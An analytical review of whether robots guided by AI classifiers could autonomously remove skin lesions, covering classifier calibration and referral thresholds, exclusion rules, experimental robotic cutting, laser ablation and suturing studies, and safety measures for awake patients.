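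Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) drew a decision curve for real skin lesions in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*. Dermatologists at a New York cancer centre recorded how they would manage 603 lesions suspected of melanoma, both before and after seeing a program's score for each. All the lesions were then biopsied, and 95 were melanomas. At a threshold of 5%, using the score was equivalent to avoiding 15 to 20 unnecessary biopsies per 100 lesions without missing a melanoma. Below 2%, biopsying every lesion was better.

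The curve describes dermatologists who had seen the score, so it does not show how the program would perform alone. It also leaves out 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas. Still, 0.11% is far below 2%, the threshold at which testing every lesion did better than even specialists using software. This is a further reason not to let a machine destroy lesions that might be melanoma.

### What makes a threshold fail

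A threshold on a probability works only if the scores are calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction by ten. The program would still rank patients just as well, but someone with a 40% risk would be told 4%. If a removal robot had the same error, a lesion with a 4% risk would score 0.4% and fall below the 2.2% referral threshold.

Ordinary training choices can make a network poorly calibrated. Cancers are rare, so developers often train the network on a higher proportion of them than a clinic would see, which distorts its scores. Shafie and colleagues did this and did not treat their scores as probabilities. According to *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, most skin-lesion networks are overconfident even when an image is poor or unlike anything in the training data.

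A change in how common cancer is also shifts the probabilities. If cancers and benign lesions each look the same in both clinics, the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of cancer in the new clinic ÷ odds in the old clinic)

Suppose developers calibrate a program in a cosmetic clinic where 0.5% of lesions are malignant, and a hospital then uses it for urgent referrals, of which 6% are malignant. A lesion that the program gives a 0.2% risk of malignancy now has a risk of about 2.5%, so the robot would remove a lesion that it should refer to a clinician. Moving a program from the hospital to the clinic would make the robot too cautious, which is safer but sends more people to a clinician unnecessarily. Conformal guarantees fail in the same way, as Mehrtens and colleagues showed by changing the mix of diagnoses in a set of tissue images.

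A classifier can perform much worse on images from a new kind of camera. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, developed a classifier on two sets of dermoscopic images and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, fell from 74% to 55%. Its calibration also got worse, and it could accept a smaller share of cases. Its ability to rank lesions held up better, so a validation study that reported only ranking, as many do, could miss the failure that matters most for setting a threshold.

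Recalibration can partly fix this. In the tissue experiment, recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee. But each new camera or clinic would need its own set of lesions with confirmed diagnoses, and cancers are scarce in the clinics where a removal robot would be most useful.

Unfamiliar lesion types are harder to handle because recalibration on common lesions does not cover them. A separate detector could identify unfamiliar images, but when Shakir and colleagues tested one on lesions whose diagnoses the program had not learned, its ability to distinguish them from familiar ones was limited.

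### Fixed exclusions

Because the probabilities are least reliable for unusual lesions and patients, a removal robot should also have fixed exclusions, which send a case to a clinician whatever the score. Four seem justified:

- Site: palms, soles, nails, genitals and mucosal surfaces.
- History: a previous skin cancer, or an earlier biopsy or treatment of the same lesion.
- Recent change in size, shape or colour, or new bleeding.
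- Melanocytic doubt: any suspicion that the lesion comes from pigment cells, unless it is plainly an ordinary mole. If the machine destroys tissue, ordinary moles should be excluded too.

The rules on site and history resemble those DERM and the NHS already apply. A score cannot replace the rule on site. PROVE-AI, for example, included only five lesions on palms or soles, none of them a melanoma, so it provides no evidence that the program can find melanoma there.

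PROVE-AI also allows a rough test of the rule on change. At its preset threshold, the program missed three of the 95 melanomas. Marchetti and colleagues' subgroup figures imply that dermatologists had given change as a reason for biopsy in all three, so the rule would have caught them. But the dermatologists did not list patient-reported change for any of the three, so a robot that relied on the patient's answers might have missed them anyway. It would probably need earlier images for comparison.

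The main objection to such rules is that they refer too many benign lesions. By the same figures, the rule on change would also have referred about 123 of the 190 benign lesions that the program cleared. The 126 extra referrals would have included 3 melanomas, or 2.4%, just above the 2.2% threshold. With one fewer melanoma, the rule would not have been worthwhile if the robot kept the tissue, but it would still have been well worthwhile if the robot destroyed it.

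The exclusions come on top of thresholds that already defer many benign lesions. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* notes that the PROVE-AI program flagged about six in ten lesions that were not melanoma. DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in 2024 for primary care doctors, has a sensitivity of 95.5% but a specificity of only 20.7% to 32.5%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*. DERM cannot assess roughly a quarter of lesions. If fixed exclusions removed a quarter of the 10,000 lesions in the worked example, and cancer were equally common among them, the total deferred would rise from 31% to 48% at the example's higher specificity and from 60% to 70% at the lower. A robot that refers half its patients or more may not be worth buying, and it would add to clinicians' workload.

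The objection is serious, but it is stronger against some exclusions than others. On the head and neck, the PROVE-AI program cleared only 17% of lesions that were not melanoma, compared with 45% on the trunk, so excluding the face would add few referrals. The rule on change adds the most unnecessary referrals, because benign growths change too, and change is often why people want them removed. A service could relax it for skin tags and other lesions that are easy to recognise. It could also record what clinicians find in each excluded group, and drop an exclusion if they find almost no cancers among several thousand patients.

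### Who should set L

Every threshold implies a value for L, even if nobody has written it down. A company that let a robot remove every lesion that the program with 73% specificity cleared would be treating a missed cancer as no worse than about 255 reviews. Vickers and colleagues argue that people need a view on the threshold before they can use a model's predictions to make a decision.

Patients have the strongest claim to set L, because they bear the loss, and their preferences differ. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants any lethal cancer found early, with an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment of suspicious lesions and worried about software working without a clinician's review, which suggests a high L. But few patients could give L a number, and someone who wants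 a blemish gone before a wedding may underrate a small risk.

Clinicians know the consequences better, but they disagree with one another. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* observes that each provider has an internal threshold, which also varies from patient to patient. Among the five dermatologists who enrolled most of the lesions in PROVE-AI, the number of biopsies for each melanoma found ranged from 1.9 to 16.9. Some of that variation reflects differences between their patients, but a machine that copied one doctor's habits would still behave very differently from one that copied another's. A private clinic also has a conflict of interest, because it may lose the fee for every lesion it refers, while the consequences of a missed cancer fall mostly on the patient and on whoever treats them later.

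A regulator should probably set a maximum threshold for each method of removal, much lower for destructive removal than for excision with histology. Patients could then ask for a lower threshold but not a higher one. Clinicians would supply local estimates of c and s, and manufacturers would have to publish the L that their settings imply. This would prevent adults from choosing a greater risk to avoid a referral. That seems reasonable while the risk estimates are so uncertain, because patients cannot make an informed choice about a risk that nobody has measured well.

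## How a robot plans the cut, removes the lesion and closes the wound

Robots have cut tumour-shaped pieces out of animal tissue and stitched practice wounds with little human help, usually with errors of one or two millimetres. The experiments used dead tissue, mice or artificial models, not living human skin. Most of the experiments come from Johns Hopkins and Duke, where engineers work mainly on cancers inside the body. Surgeons remove those cancers with wide margins, so a cut that strays by a millimetre often does no harm. A benign skin lesion needs a margin of perhaps 1 or 2 mm, in skin only a few millimetres thick, so the same error could cut through the margin.

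### Finding the border

In most of the experiments, people showed the robot where the tumour was. In *Autonomous System for Tumor Resection (ASTR)*, Ge, Kam and colleagues (2023) used black ink to draw mock tumours about 2 cm across on pig tongues, and added markers that glow in near-infrared light. One camera recorded colour and distance, and a second detected the markers, which remain visible through blood and charred tissue. The robot combined the two views to locate the outline in three dimensions and track it as the tongue changed shape. The mock tumours were ordinary tongue tissue marked with ink, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could find a real tumour.

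*TumorMap*, from Duke, describes a robot that looks for the tumour itself. It shines a violet laser at one point at a time and measures the faint light the tissue gives off in response, which differs between tumours and healthy tissue. A neural network labels each point as tumour or healthy, and the software draws an outline around the tumour points. In the mouse experiments, the robot measured 64 points, 1.86 mm apart, over a 13 mm square. With points this far apart, one wrong label can move the border by nearly 2 mm.

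The network's labels were often wrong. The researchers trained it on four mice and tested it on two others, in 15 combinations for each of two tumour types, and accuracy ranged from 32% to 83%. In testing, the version later used to guide the removal of bone tumours found 77 of 79 tumour points but also labelled 35 of 44 healthy points as tumour. The tumours were sarcomas in the leg, which the researchers exposed by removing the skin, so the figures do not apply to moles. They do suggest that a sensor tuned on a few animals can fail on others.

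Most skin lesions are easier to outline, because they lie on the surface and differ in colour or texture from the skin around them. But the border of a pale lesion can be faint, and the local anaesthetic makes it fainter because the injected fluid swells the skin and adrenaline turns it white. A robot should map the lesion before the injection and put reference marks on the surrounding skin, as Ge and colleagues did on the tongue, so it can recover the outline afterwards.

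### Estimating the depth

A surface camera cannot show how deep a lesion goes. Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins group, says in *Robotic surgeon precisely removes cancerous tumors* (Deutschman, 2024) that surgeons also struggle to judge how deep to go, though they measure the side margins with a small ruler.

ASTR's target was an ink mark, which has no real thickness, so the researchers gave the robot an assumed depth and it cut 5 mm beyond that. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, a later study from the same group, describes this as cutting a margin without a tumour. The later study used kidney models with a distinct tumour inside. The researchers took a CT scan of each patient's kidney, simulated how the kidney would deform as a surgeon cut it, and trained a neural network to infer the hidden tumour from the part of the surface that a camera could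 see. During the later, deeper cuts, the network's estimate of the tumour's centre was off by 2.1 mm on average. A CT scan and a trained network for each mole would be impractical, and the error is about as large as the whole margin around a benign skin lesion.

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) suits skin better. It uses reflected light to show layers of tissue below the surface in much finer detail than CT. In *See, Plan, Cut*, Prakash, Wang and colleagues (2025) mounted an OCT scanner on a robot arm. Each scan covered about 7 by 8 mm, with pixels roughly 0.014 mm wide, and reached 2 to 4 mm deep depending on the material. In skin, the useful depth is usually a millimetre or two, which is enough to show the base of a seborrhoeic keratosis but not the far wall of a cyst or the bottom of a deep mole.

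Prakash and colleagues buried a 3 mm ball bearing in a block of gel to test whether the robot could avoid a hidden object. The robot located the ball in the scan, planned a clearance of 0.2 mm and made shallower cuts above it. A metal ball is far easier to see in an OCT image than the underside of a mole.

Depth matters more for some techniques than for others. To remove a skin tag, a robot can work from the surrounding skin surface, which it can see. An elliptical excision usually goes down to the fat, a natural layer that leaves some room for error. The deep shave is the hardest, because the blade must pass beneath the whole lesion but stay within the skin. However, it is one of the two techniques that best preserve a pigmented lesion for the pathologist.

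### Cutting tissue that moves

One of ASTR's two arms holds an electrosurgical needle, which cuts by heating tissue with an electric current, and the other holds a suction cup. The researchers first stretched the tongue with stitches, as surgeons do. The robot cut around the tumour 5 mm outside the ink, then lifted the piece with the suction cup and cut beneath it. A person watched the live pictures, approved the plan for each stage and could stop the arms at any time.

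The robot completed all six operations without cutting through the marked tumour. Its average error was 0.73 mm at the surface and 1.89 mm in depth. An experienced surgeon, who did three operations for comparison, was also accurate to within a millimetre at the surface. Krieger told Deutschman that the robot "really shows improvement" on depth, but Ge and colleagues found the difference was not statistically significant. With so few operations, only a very large difference could have reached significance. On skin, an average depth error of 1.89 mm could make a deep shave cut through to the fat, or leave the bottom of a mole behind.

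The kidney study is the best evidence on what happens when soft tissue shifts during an operation. The robot operated on models made of hydrogel, a water-based gel that conducts electricity and so can be cut electrosurgically. In one version, the robot photographed the surface again before planning each deep cut, and a supervisor approved every plan. It removed all eight tumours in 77 cuts without cutting into any of them, taking about 12 minutes for each. In the other version, the robot relied on a single picture taken at the start, on the assumption that the tumour and its margin would keep their shape. All four of those operations failed. The robot punctured the tumour in three, and the supervisor stopped the fourth because the tool came too close to the tumour.

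Skin also changes shape during surgery. It is under tension, so the edges of a cut spring apart and the loosened piece shrinks. A plan based on a picture taken before the first cut would soon be out of date. The robot would have to image the skin again after each cut, which would slow the operation.

Even the successful version would be hard to use with a narrower margin. The researchers aimed for 6 mm, and the average error was 1.6 mm, but at the closest point in each operation the margin averaged only 2.2 mm, almost 4 mm less than planned. A kidney surgeon might accept that, since no tumour remained. With a planned margin of 2 mm, the same shortfall would have taken the needle well into the lesion. The supervisor would also have less time to react. The needle moved at 2 mm per second, so it would take about three seconds to cross a 6 mm margin but only one second to cross a 2 mm margin.

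### Heat and cutting speed

An electrosurgical needle burns the tissue beside the cut if it moves too slowly, and snags the tissue and drags it out of place if it moves too fast. Surgeons adjust their speed by eye, but earlier versions of ASTR moved at a fixed speed.

Riaziat, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Velocity Optimization via Thermal Imaging Enhances Autonomous Tumor Resection*, used a thermal camera to adjust the speed during the cut. The camera provides two measurements. The width of the band hotter than 60°C, the temperature at which tissue starts to break down, indicates how far the burn is spreading. The hottest point in the picture marks the needle tip, and if that point shifts from its resting position, the tissue is dragging on the needle. About 30 times a second, the program updates its estimates of the tissue's properties and chooses the speed v with the lowest cost:

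cost = (cutting force at v)² + (width of the heated band at v)² + terms that keep the motion smooth

As speed increases, the force rises and the heated band narrows, so the best speed lies between the extremes. The researchers gave force and heat equal weight. They compared the method with two fixed speeds, using three pig tongues for each.

| Speed of the needle | Average margin error | Depth reached (target 5 mm) | Width of heat damage | Time for the cut |
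|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm per second, as in ASTR | 0.98 mm | 3.65 mm | 0.52 mm | 52 seconds |
| 7 mm per second, as measured in a surgeon | 1.68 mm | 3.20 mm | 0.29 mm | 19 seconds |
| Adjusted by thermal camera | 0.69 mm | 4.13 mm | 0.25 mm | 22 seconds |

Cutting at the adjusted speed was clearly more accurate than cutting at the fast speed, and burned clearly less tissue than cutting at the slow speed. It was also more accurate than the slow speed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.41). A surgeon who did not know which method had made each cut rated the adjusted and slow cuts four out of five, but found the adjusted cut more jagged. The robot cut only around the outline and did not free the piece from below.

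All three methods cut too shallow, by 0.9 to 1.8 mm on average. The thermal camera does not measure depth, and Riaziat and colleagues call for future systems to monitor depth during the cut. For a skin robot, this monitoring seems more urgent than further improving accuracy at the surface.

Heat also matters more on skin because the pathologist has to read the edge of the specimen, and burned cells are hard to interpret. The Irish GP study counted a margin of 1 mm or less as inadequate, and a burn of 0.25 to 0.5 mm takes up a quarter to a half of that. A cold blade would avoid the burn, but it pushes and stretches the skin as it cuts, and none of these robots used one to cut along an outline.

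### Removing tissue by laser

A laser touches nothing, so it does not drag the tissue, and its heat seals small blood vessels as it cuts. The difficulty is controlling the depth. A scalpel cuts to wherever its tip is, whereas a laser pulse leaves a pit whose shape depends on the beam and the tissue. Prakash and colleagues predicted the pit with a formula:

depth at distance r from the centre = A × max(0, E × exp[−½(r²/σ²)ᴾ] − φ)

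Here E is the energy delivered, φ is the minimum energy needed to cut, A depends on the laser and the tissue, σ sets the width of the pit, and P sets the steepness of its walls. With P = 1, the pit is shaped like an upside-down bell. The fitted value of P for the laser was about 12.7, which gives a flat bottom and steep sides.

The planning program simulates many random sequences of pulses, discards any that would damage a protected structure, and picks the sequence whose predicted hole comes closest to the target. After nine pulses, the robot scans the hole with OCT and uses the scan to plan again.

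The target was a square well 6 mm across and 2 mm deep in gel. Without new scans, the robot left 47% of the target uncut because the beam lost focus as the hole deepened. The planned and actual holes overlapped by only 21% (their shared volume divided by their combined volume). With repeated scans, the overlap rose to 60%, but the robot left 26% of the target uncut and removed 19% too much. The typical depth error fell from 1.01 to 0.84 mm. Prakash and colleagues consider this error acceptable for brain surgery, where they use a limit of 1 mm, but it is more than 40% of the planned depth.

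They then tried the robot on a piece of pig abdomen but didn't measure the error, so every accuracy figure comes from gel. They first had to coat the tissue with ink because it absorbed so little of the laser's light, though they suggest that a carbon dioxide laser would avoid this step. The robot removed a block of 4 by 4 by 2 mm, less accurately than in gel. Debris from the cut scattered the beam and settled on the window in front of the laser, and the program still used the pit formula it had learned from gel. That formula also ignores heat buildup over repeated pulses. Duke University's *See, Plan, Cut* (2026), an announcement from one of the laboratories involved, calls this the first time a robot has autonomously cut away a volume of tissue with a laser, which may well be right.

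The mouse experiments had a similar result. The laser's path differed from the border the robot had drawn by 0.94 mm on average. It left about 40% of the marked area uncut and burned tissue outside it equal to about 20% of that area. These figures compare the cut with the robot's own plan. They do not measure how much tumour remained, because the researchers had no complete map of the real tumour. *TumorMap* presents the undercutting as desirable caution, because the robot can remove what is left in a second pass. This is reasonable if it can still recognise the remaining tumour on a charred surface. The main consequence of incompletely removing a harmless growth is that it comes back. The worst outcome would be incomplete removal of a melanoma that the classifier had cleared, because the laser would have destroyed the top of the cancer and left the rest.

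### Learning from demonstrations

The robots described so far follow rules that engineers wrote for a particular operation. Kim, Chen and colleagues instead trained a robot on examples (*SRT-H*, *Science Robotics*, 2025). The robot carried out one stage of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the tubes attached to the gallbladder (*SRT-H* project web page, 2025). It worked on eight pig gallbladders outside the body that it had not seen before, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

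The training set contained about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. The system has two layers. The upper layer uses the camera images to generate an instruction in words, either for the next task or to correct an error, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower layer turns the instruction into movements. In some demonstrations, the researchers deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as just after a missed grasp, and showed it how to recover. In the test operations, the robot corrected itself when it overshot a tube or was about to clip two tubes instead of one.

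This ability would help with skin, which varies a great deal from person to person. But it works best for mistakes that the robot can undo, such as a missed grasp, and a cut through the middle of a mole cannot be undone. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 63% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). A clinic that removed 20 lesions a day would need a far lower failure rate than eight operations can establish.

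Small samples are common to all the experiments, and in most of them a person supplied the outline or approved the plan.

| Study | Tissue | Operations | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pig tongue, ink tumours | 6 | Error 0.73 mm at the surface, 1.89 mm in depth | Marked the tumour, approved each stage |
| Riaziat and colleagues | Pig tongue, outline cut only | 3 with adjusted speed | Margin error 0.69 mm | Chose where to place the outline |
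| *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* | Hydrogel kidneys | 8 | Margin error 1.6 mm, no tumour cut | Approved every plan |
| Prakash and colleagues | Gel; one test on pig abdomen | Few | Depth error 0.84 mm in gel, not measured in pig | Set the target, checked the window for debris |
| *TumorMap* | Exposed tumours in mice | Few | 0.94 mm from the robot's own border | None during removal |
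| Kim and colleagues | Pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 | All 8 completed | None |

### Checking that the lesion is out

After the cut, a robot needs to check whether any of the lesion remains. Prakash and colleagues used OCT to measure the shape of the hole, but OCT does not reliably show whether the cells at the bottom are normal. In the kidney study, the researchers CT-scanned the removed piece, which worked only because they had mixed a contrast agent into the artificial tumour. According to that study, surgeons usually learn that they have cut into a tumour only when the pathology report arrives.

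Dermatologists can already check for remaining cancer during an operation. In Mohs surgery, which they use mainly for basal and squamous cell carcinomas in places such as the face, the surgeon removes a thin layer of skin and examines its entire edge and underside with a microscope while the patient waits. If cancer remains at one spot, the surgeon removes another layer from only that spot and repeats this until the edges are clear.

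Rox Anderson, a dermatologist known for his work on medical lasers, has proposed a robot that would scan a skin tumour and remove it by laser, instead of using the microscope and scalpel of Mohs surgery. This could save time, because each round of Mohs surgery involves a wait for laboratory work, while a scan takes seconds. The two Duke robots contain early versions of the necessary parts.

The main objection is that the imaging is not yet good enough to replace the microscope. In *TumorMap*, the sensor's accuracy against microscope slides ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on which mice were used for training. In 5 of 18 combinations, it did not recognise a single healthy point. A robot relying on such a sensor would either keep cutting into normal skin or stop too soon. Laser cutting also makes the next image worse by leaving char and debris on the surface. Once the laser has vaporised a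 layer, no pathologist can check the robot's reading of it.

A robot that cut the layers and had a human read them would avoid the last problem and keep the part of Mohs surgery that works. Either version would treat known cancers, which the robot considered here should refer to a clinician. For benign lesions, the map is the more useful idea to borrow. If the robot marked the specimen so that the pathologist could identify each edge, a surgeon who later had to remove more skin would know where to cut.

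### Stopping the bleeding

None of these experiments properly tested how a robot handles bleeding. Gel and excised organs have no circulation, so the robot never has to find a bleeding vessel or decide whether to stop. Kim and colleagues came closest by adding red dye to simulate blood. Their robot still performed well, although it had not seen the dye in training. The dye changed how the tissue looked, but it did not keep welling up and covering the cut as blood does.

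Electrosurgery and lasers seal small vessels as they work, which is a strong reason for engineers to prefer them. A robot that used a blade would need a separate step to stop the bleeding. After a shave, it could probably dab on aluminium chloride as a clinician does, then take another picture to see whether the red area was still growing. That seems much easier to engineer than suturing. Blood also interferes with the earlier steps. *TumorMap* lists bloody surfaces among the likely reasons for its sensor's errors, and a camera cannot follow the edge of a lesion through a pool of blood.

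### Closing the wound

Suturing is harder to automate than cutting, because the robot has to manage a curved, slippery needle and a loose thread as well as the tissue. STAR, a robot from Krieger's group, has joined two ends of a pig's intestine, as Deutschman recounts, so autonomous stitching of real tissue is possible. However, *STITCH 2.0* (Hari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that STAR relied on tracking markers that operating theatres do not have.

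Hari and colleagues used a research version of the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, with two grippers and a pair of ordinary cameras. The software builds a three-dimensional model of the wound and spaces six stitches evenly along it. For each stitch, one gripper pushes the needle through both edges. The grippers sweep the thread clear, and the second gripper then pulls the needle out, tightens the thread and hands the needle back. Before each grasp, the software estimates the needle's position 10 to 15 times and combines the results, because a single estimate of where the needle ends can be wrong by 3 to 5 mm.

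The system was tested in 15 trials of six stitches on a soft training pad and compared with its predecessor. In other trials, a person could step in once or twice, for example to untangle the thread or turn the needle.

| System | Average stitches completed, of 6 | Wound closed | Time per stitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| STITCH 1.0 | 2.93 | 22.3% | 159 seconds |
| STITCH 2.0 | 4.87 | 74.4% | 99 seconds |
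| STITCH 2.0, one human correction allowed | 5.53 | 87.8% | 103 seconds |
| STITCH 2.0, two human corrections allowed | 6.00 | 100% | 102 seconds |

A single stitch succeeded 87% of the time. At that rate, if stitches were independent, the robot would complete six in a row only about 43% of the time. Of the 11 failures without human help, five happened as the needle went in, three came from poor needle alignment and three from the thread. Two human corrections were always enough, so the system could already be useful to a nurse standing beside it. It would not save the nurse time, because six stitches take the robot about ten minutes, while Hari and colleagues estimate that a surgeon needs 5 to 10 seconds for each.

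The pad was also easier to suture than skin. Its wound was straight and raised in a ridge, so the needle could pass through without turning all the way through the tissue. An elliptical cut in skin leaves a flat, gaping wound, and the robot has to pull the edges together against the skin's tension. The needle was 40 mm long, much larger than those doctors normally use on skin, and a smaller one would be harder for the cameras to find.

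Later work has dealt with parts of the problem. In *Reeling It In*, Huang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that finds a dropped needle by picking up the thread and following it, which avoids the risk of pinching the patient when grabbing at a needle on tissue. It succeeded in more than 95% of trials when the thread lay in a simple shape, 70% when the thread looped over itself and 65% when something partly hid the thread and needle. The system still relied on some human input because it used a manual method to order the points along the thread. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests a less ambitious approach, in which the surgeon sews and a robot trained on examples handles the thread. It concludes that this kind of help is feasible.

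Alternatively, a robot could avoid stitches. Adhesive strips or skin glue might close some small wounds, and would be much simpler for a robot to use than a needle. For raised lesions, shaving is the best compromise because it avoids stitching, the least reliable step, and still provides a specimen, unlike laser removal. But the robots in published studies cut with electric current, lasers or scissors, and nobody seems to have tested an autonomous shave, even on pig skin.

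### The nearest procedure

Snipping off a skin tag is probably the skin procedure closest to what robots can already do. It involves gripping a soft structure and cutting through a narrow part of it, much as Kim and colleagues' robot did with the tubes of the gallbladder. A skin tag hangs from a stalk, so its border is obvious and its depth hardly matters. The wound needs no stitches, and the whole growth can go to the laboratory. But a nurse with scissors can remove a tag in seconds, so a robot would save very little. DERM's list of benign types also does not include skin tags, so the robot would need different software to classify them as benign.

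Punching out a small mole from the back or upper arm would be more useful, and it may be the next easiest. The hair-transplant robot ARTAS already cuts around follicles in the scalps of living patients, which is the best evidence that a machine can make small, repeated cuts in human skin. To remove a mole, a robot would have to centre a circular blade on it, push the blade through to the fat, lift the core and cut it free. Centring seems achievable, since the cutting laser in *TumorMap* hit printed targets with an average error of 0.19 mm. A 6 mm punch centred on a 4 mm mole leaves a 1 mm margin all round, so a 0.19 mm error would be tolerable, but a 1 mm error would bring the blade to the edge of the mole. A person could then close the wound with a stitch.

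ARTAS removes follicles about a millimetre wide and does not have to remove a lesion whole. No robot has been shown to find the edge and base of a lesion in living human skin, remove it completely, stop the bleeding and close the wound. No one has compared the scars a robot leaves with those a doctor leaves. Trials on fresh pig skin, and then on skin that surgeons were already going to remove, could answer the questions about finding a lesion's edge and base with little extra risk to patients.

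## Working on an awake, moving patient

Patients stay awake during minor skin surgery, so a removal robot would have to handle movement, which was absent from the experiments on gel and dead tissue. Robots have already drawn blood, fired cosmetic lasers, reshaped teeth and harvested hair follicles while people were awake. They mainly do this by holding the body part still or acting so briefly that movement hardly matters. Both approaches are harder to use when cutting out a mole, because the procedure takes minutes and depends on soft skin staying in the expected position.

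### How an awake patient moves

Breathing lifts the skin of the chest and back by a few millimetres, but it is slow and regular, so software can predict it. Talking moves the face and neck less predictably. Flinching is the hardest movement to handle, because it is fast and comes without warning. To avoid cutting into the lesion, a robot has to satisfy this condition:

speed of the skin × delay before the tool follows or stops < margin

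With a margin of 1 mm and a delay of a tenth of a second, the robot can tolerate skin moving at up to 10 mm per second. That should cover quiet breathing, but probably not a flinch. The thermal-camera robot in the previous section updated its plan about 30 times a second. If a patient jerked away at 100 mm per second (an invented figure), the skin would move more than 3 mm between updates.

Even if the patient lies still, a tool that presses or drags on the skin makes it slide over the fat beneath. A camera that tracked only the overall position of the shoulder, for example, would miss this movement, so the robot has to track the skin right beside the lesion.

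Patients often flinch from pain, and the risk of pain changes during the procedure. Lidocaine stings when injected, then numbs the skin within minutes. The numbness wears off, sooner if the lidocaine is given without adrenaline. A robot that works slowly, or stops to wait for a clinician, may still be stitching when feeling returns.

Some patients also faint. The usual cause is a vasovagal reaction, in which heart rate and blood pressure drop in response to pain, fear or the sight of blood. Having patients lie down makes fainting less likely and prevents falls, but the robot still has to detect that the patient has gone limp and take the tool out of the skin.

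### Holding the skin still or moving with it

The simplest remedy is to attach the robot to the patient. Ciriello, Gallucci and colleagues (2025), in *First in-human intervention using a semi-automated robot for tooth restorative treatment*, did this with a dental robot from the American company Perceptive. A clamp, with an insert printed to match the patient's teeth, joins the robot to the teeth around the one it will drill. A suspension system carries the robot's weight. The robot moves with the patient's head, so the drill keeps its position relative to the tooth. Dental Tribune's *Miniature intra-oral robot could transform restorative dentistry workflows* explains that a robot standing beside the patient instead has to track the head and compensate for its movement, which adds a source of error.

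Skin offers no rigid anchor of this kind. A robot could press or stick a frame onto the skin around the lesion. The hair-transplant robot ARTAS already works with a tensioner, a device that holds a patch of scalp taut. In a trial by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), *A Comparative Study on the Application of Robotic Hair Restoration Technology*, the surgeon typically had to apply it 6 to 10 times for every 1,000 grafts. If a frame stretches the skin by 20%, a margin that measures 1 mm shrinks to about 0.8 mm when the skin relaxes. A frame also would not fit in some places, such as on an eyelid or beside the nose. Even the dental clamp did not fit one of the seven people who enrolled, because it touched the cheek.

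If a robot cannot hold the skin still, it must track the skin's movement. *Robotics Meets Cosmetic Dermatology* (Muddassir, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot built for laser "rejuvenation", a cosmetic treatment that heats facial skin to stimulate collagen. A depth camera scans the face from several angles, and software divides the face into seven regions and plans a path over each. During treatment, a motion-capture system follows three markers on the upper lip and jaw, and the robot shifts its path when the head moves.

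The robot ignores movements of less than 3 mm or 4 degrees. This threshold is reasonable for laser pulses 4 mm wide, which do little harm if they land slightly off target, but a robot cutting with a 1 mm margin would have to respond to much smaller movements. Muddassir and colleagues demonstrated the tracking only on a mannequin, whose skin does not slide or stretch.

### Limits on force and speed, and ways to stop

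The laser robot has three distance sensors around its tip. If the tip comes too close to the face, the controller pushes it away, with a force that grows as the gap narrows. The researchers sent the robot towards the mannequin's face three times, and it backed off each time. A cutting robot cannot keep its distance, because its tool has to enter the skin. It would need a limit that allows the tip to touch the skin only inside the planned cut.

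Force limits are another common safeguard. According to Electronics360, a miniature dental robot from the University of Zurich and two other Swiss universities pressed with less than 5 newtons in testing, about the weight of a half-litre bottle of water. A limit like this keeps blunt parts of the machine from crushing or bruising a patient, but it is much less useful for a scalpel, which needs little force to cut skin.

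Slowing the tool gives the robot and any supervisor more time to react. At 2 mm per second, the speed of the electrosurgical needle in the early pig-tongue experiments, a blade would travel only 0.2 mm in a tenth of a second. But a slow robot is no safer if the patient moves quickly, and a longer procedure gives the patient more time to move.

If the patient moves too far, the robot has to withdraw its tool. Aletta, a blood-drawing robot from the Dutch company Vitestro that US regulators authorised in August 2026, detaches its needle and stops the draw. Its other sensors can pause the procedure and alert a supervisor, according to the FDA. A cutting robot should switch off the current or laser first and then lift the tool straight out, because moving it sideways could lengthen the cut. Withdrawal works well for a blood draw because pressure on the puncture normally stops the bleeding, but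 stopping partway through an excision leaves an open wound.

Someone also needs a way to stop the robot manually. In the dental study, the drill and the robot moved only while the dentist held down a foot pedal, which served as a dead man's switch. If no clinician were within reach, the patient could hold a similar switch. A patient in pain could stop the robot immediately by releasing it, and the robot would also stop if the patient fainted and let go. A frightened person may grip harder instead, so the better choice would be the type used on many industrial robots, which stops the machine whether the switch is released or squeezed hard.

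### Eye protection, the right lesion and numb skin

The cosmetic robot's laser is invisible and can damage the retina. Volunteers therefore wore protective glasses, and the researchers covered their eyebrows with tape and their hair with thick cloth. In a later trial (Chan, Ip and colleagues, 2021, *A Split-face Study of Novel Robotic Prototype vs Human Operator*), the software also steered the laser around the eyes, lips, eyebrows and hairline. Patients still need glasses with such software, because a sudden turn of the head could bring an eye under the beam. A robot should refer lesions on or next to the eyelids to a clinician.

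A skin robot must also treat the right lesion. With Aletta, people do much of the equivalent checking. A health worker labels the tubes and loads them in the correct order, and Vitestro plans to add an identity check by connecting the robot to the laboratory's computer system (Albert, 2025). A skin robot could mislabel a specimen, and it could also remove the wrong growth. A person with 50 moles cannot see most of those on their back, and may not know which one the software cleared.

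Before the injection, the robot should photograph the lesion again and stop if the picture does not match the one the software assessed. It could also show the patient a wider photograph with the lesion circled and ask them to confirm that it is the right one. After the injection, the robot would have to rely on marks on the surrounding skin, and these must survive disinfectant. In the hair-transplant trial, the men agreed to have small pigment marks in their scalps so that the researchers could find the same patches again, but few people would accept a lasting mark to have a blemish removed.

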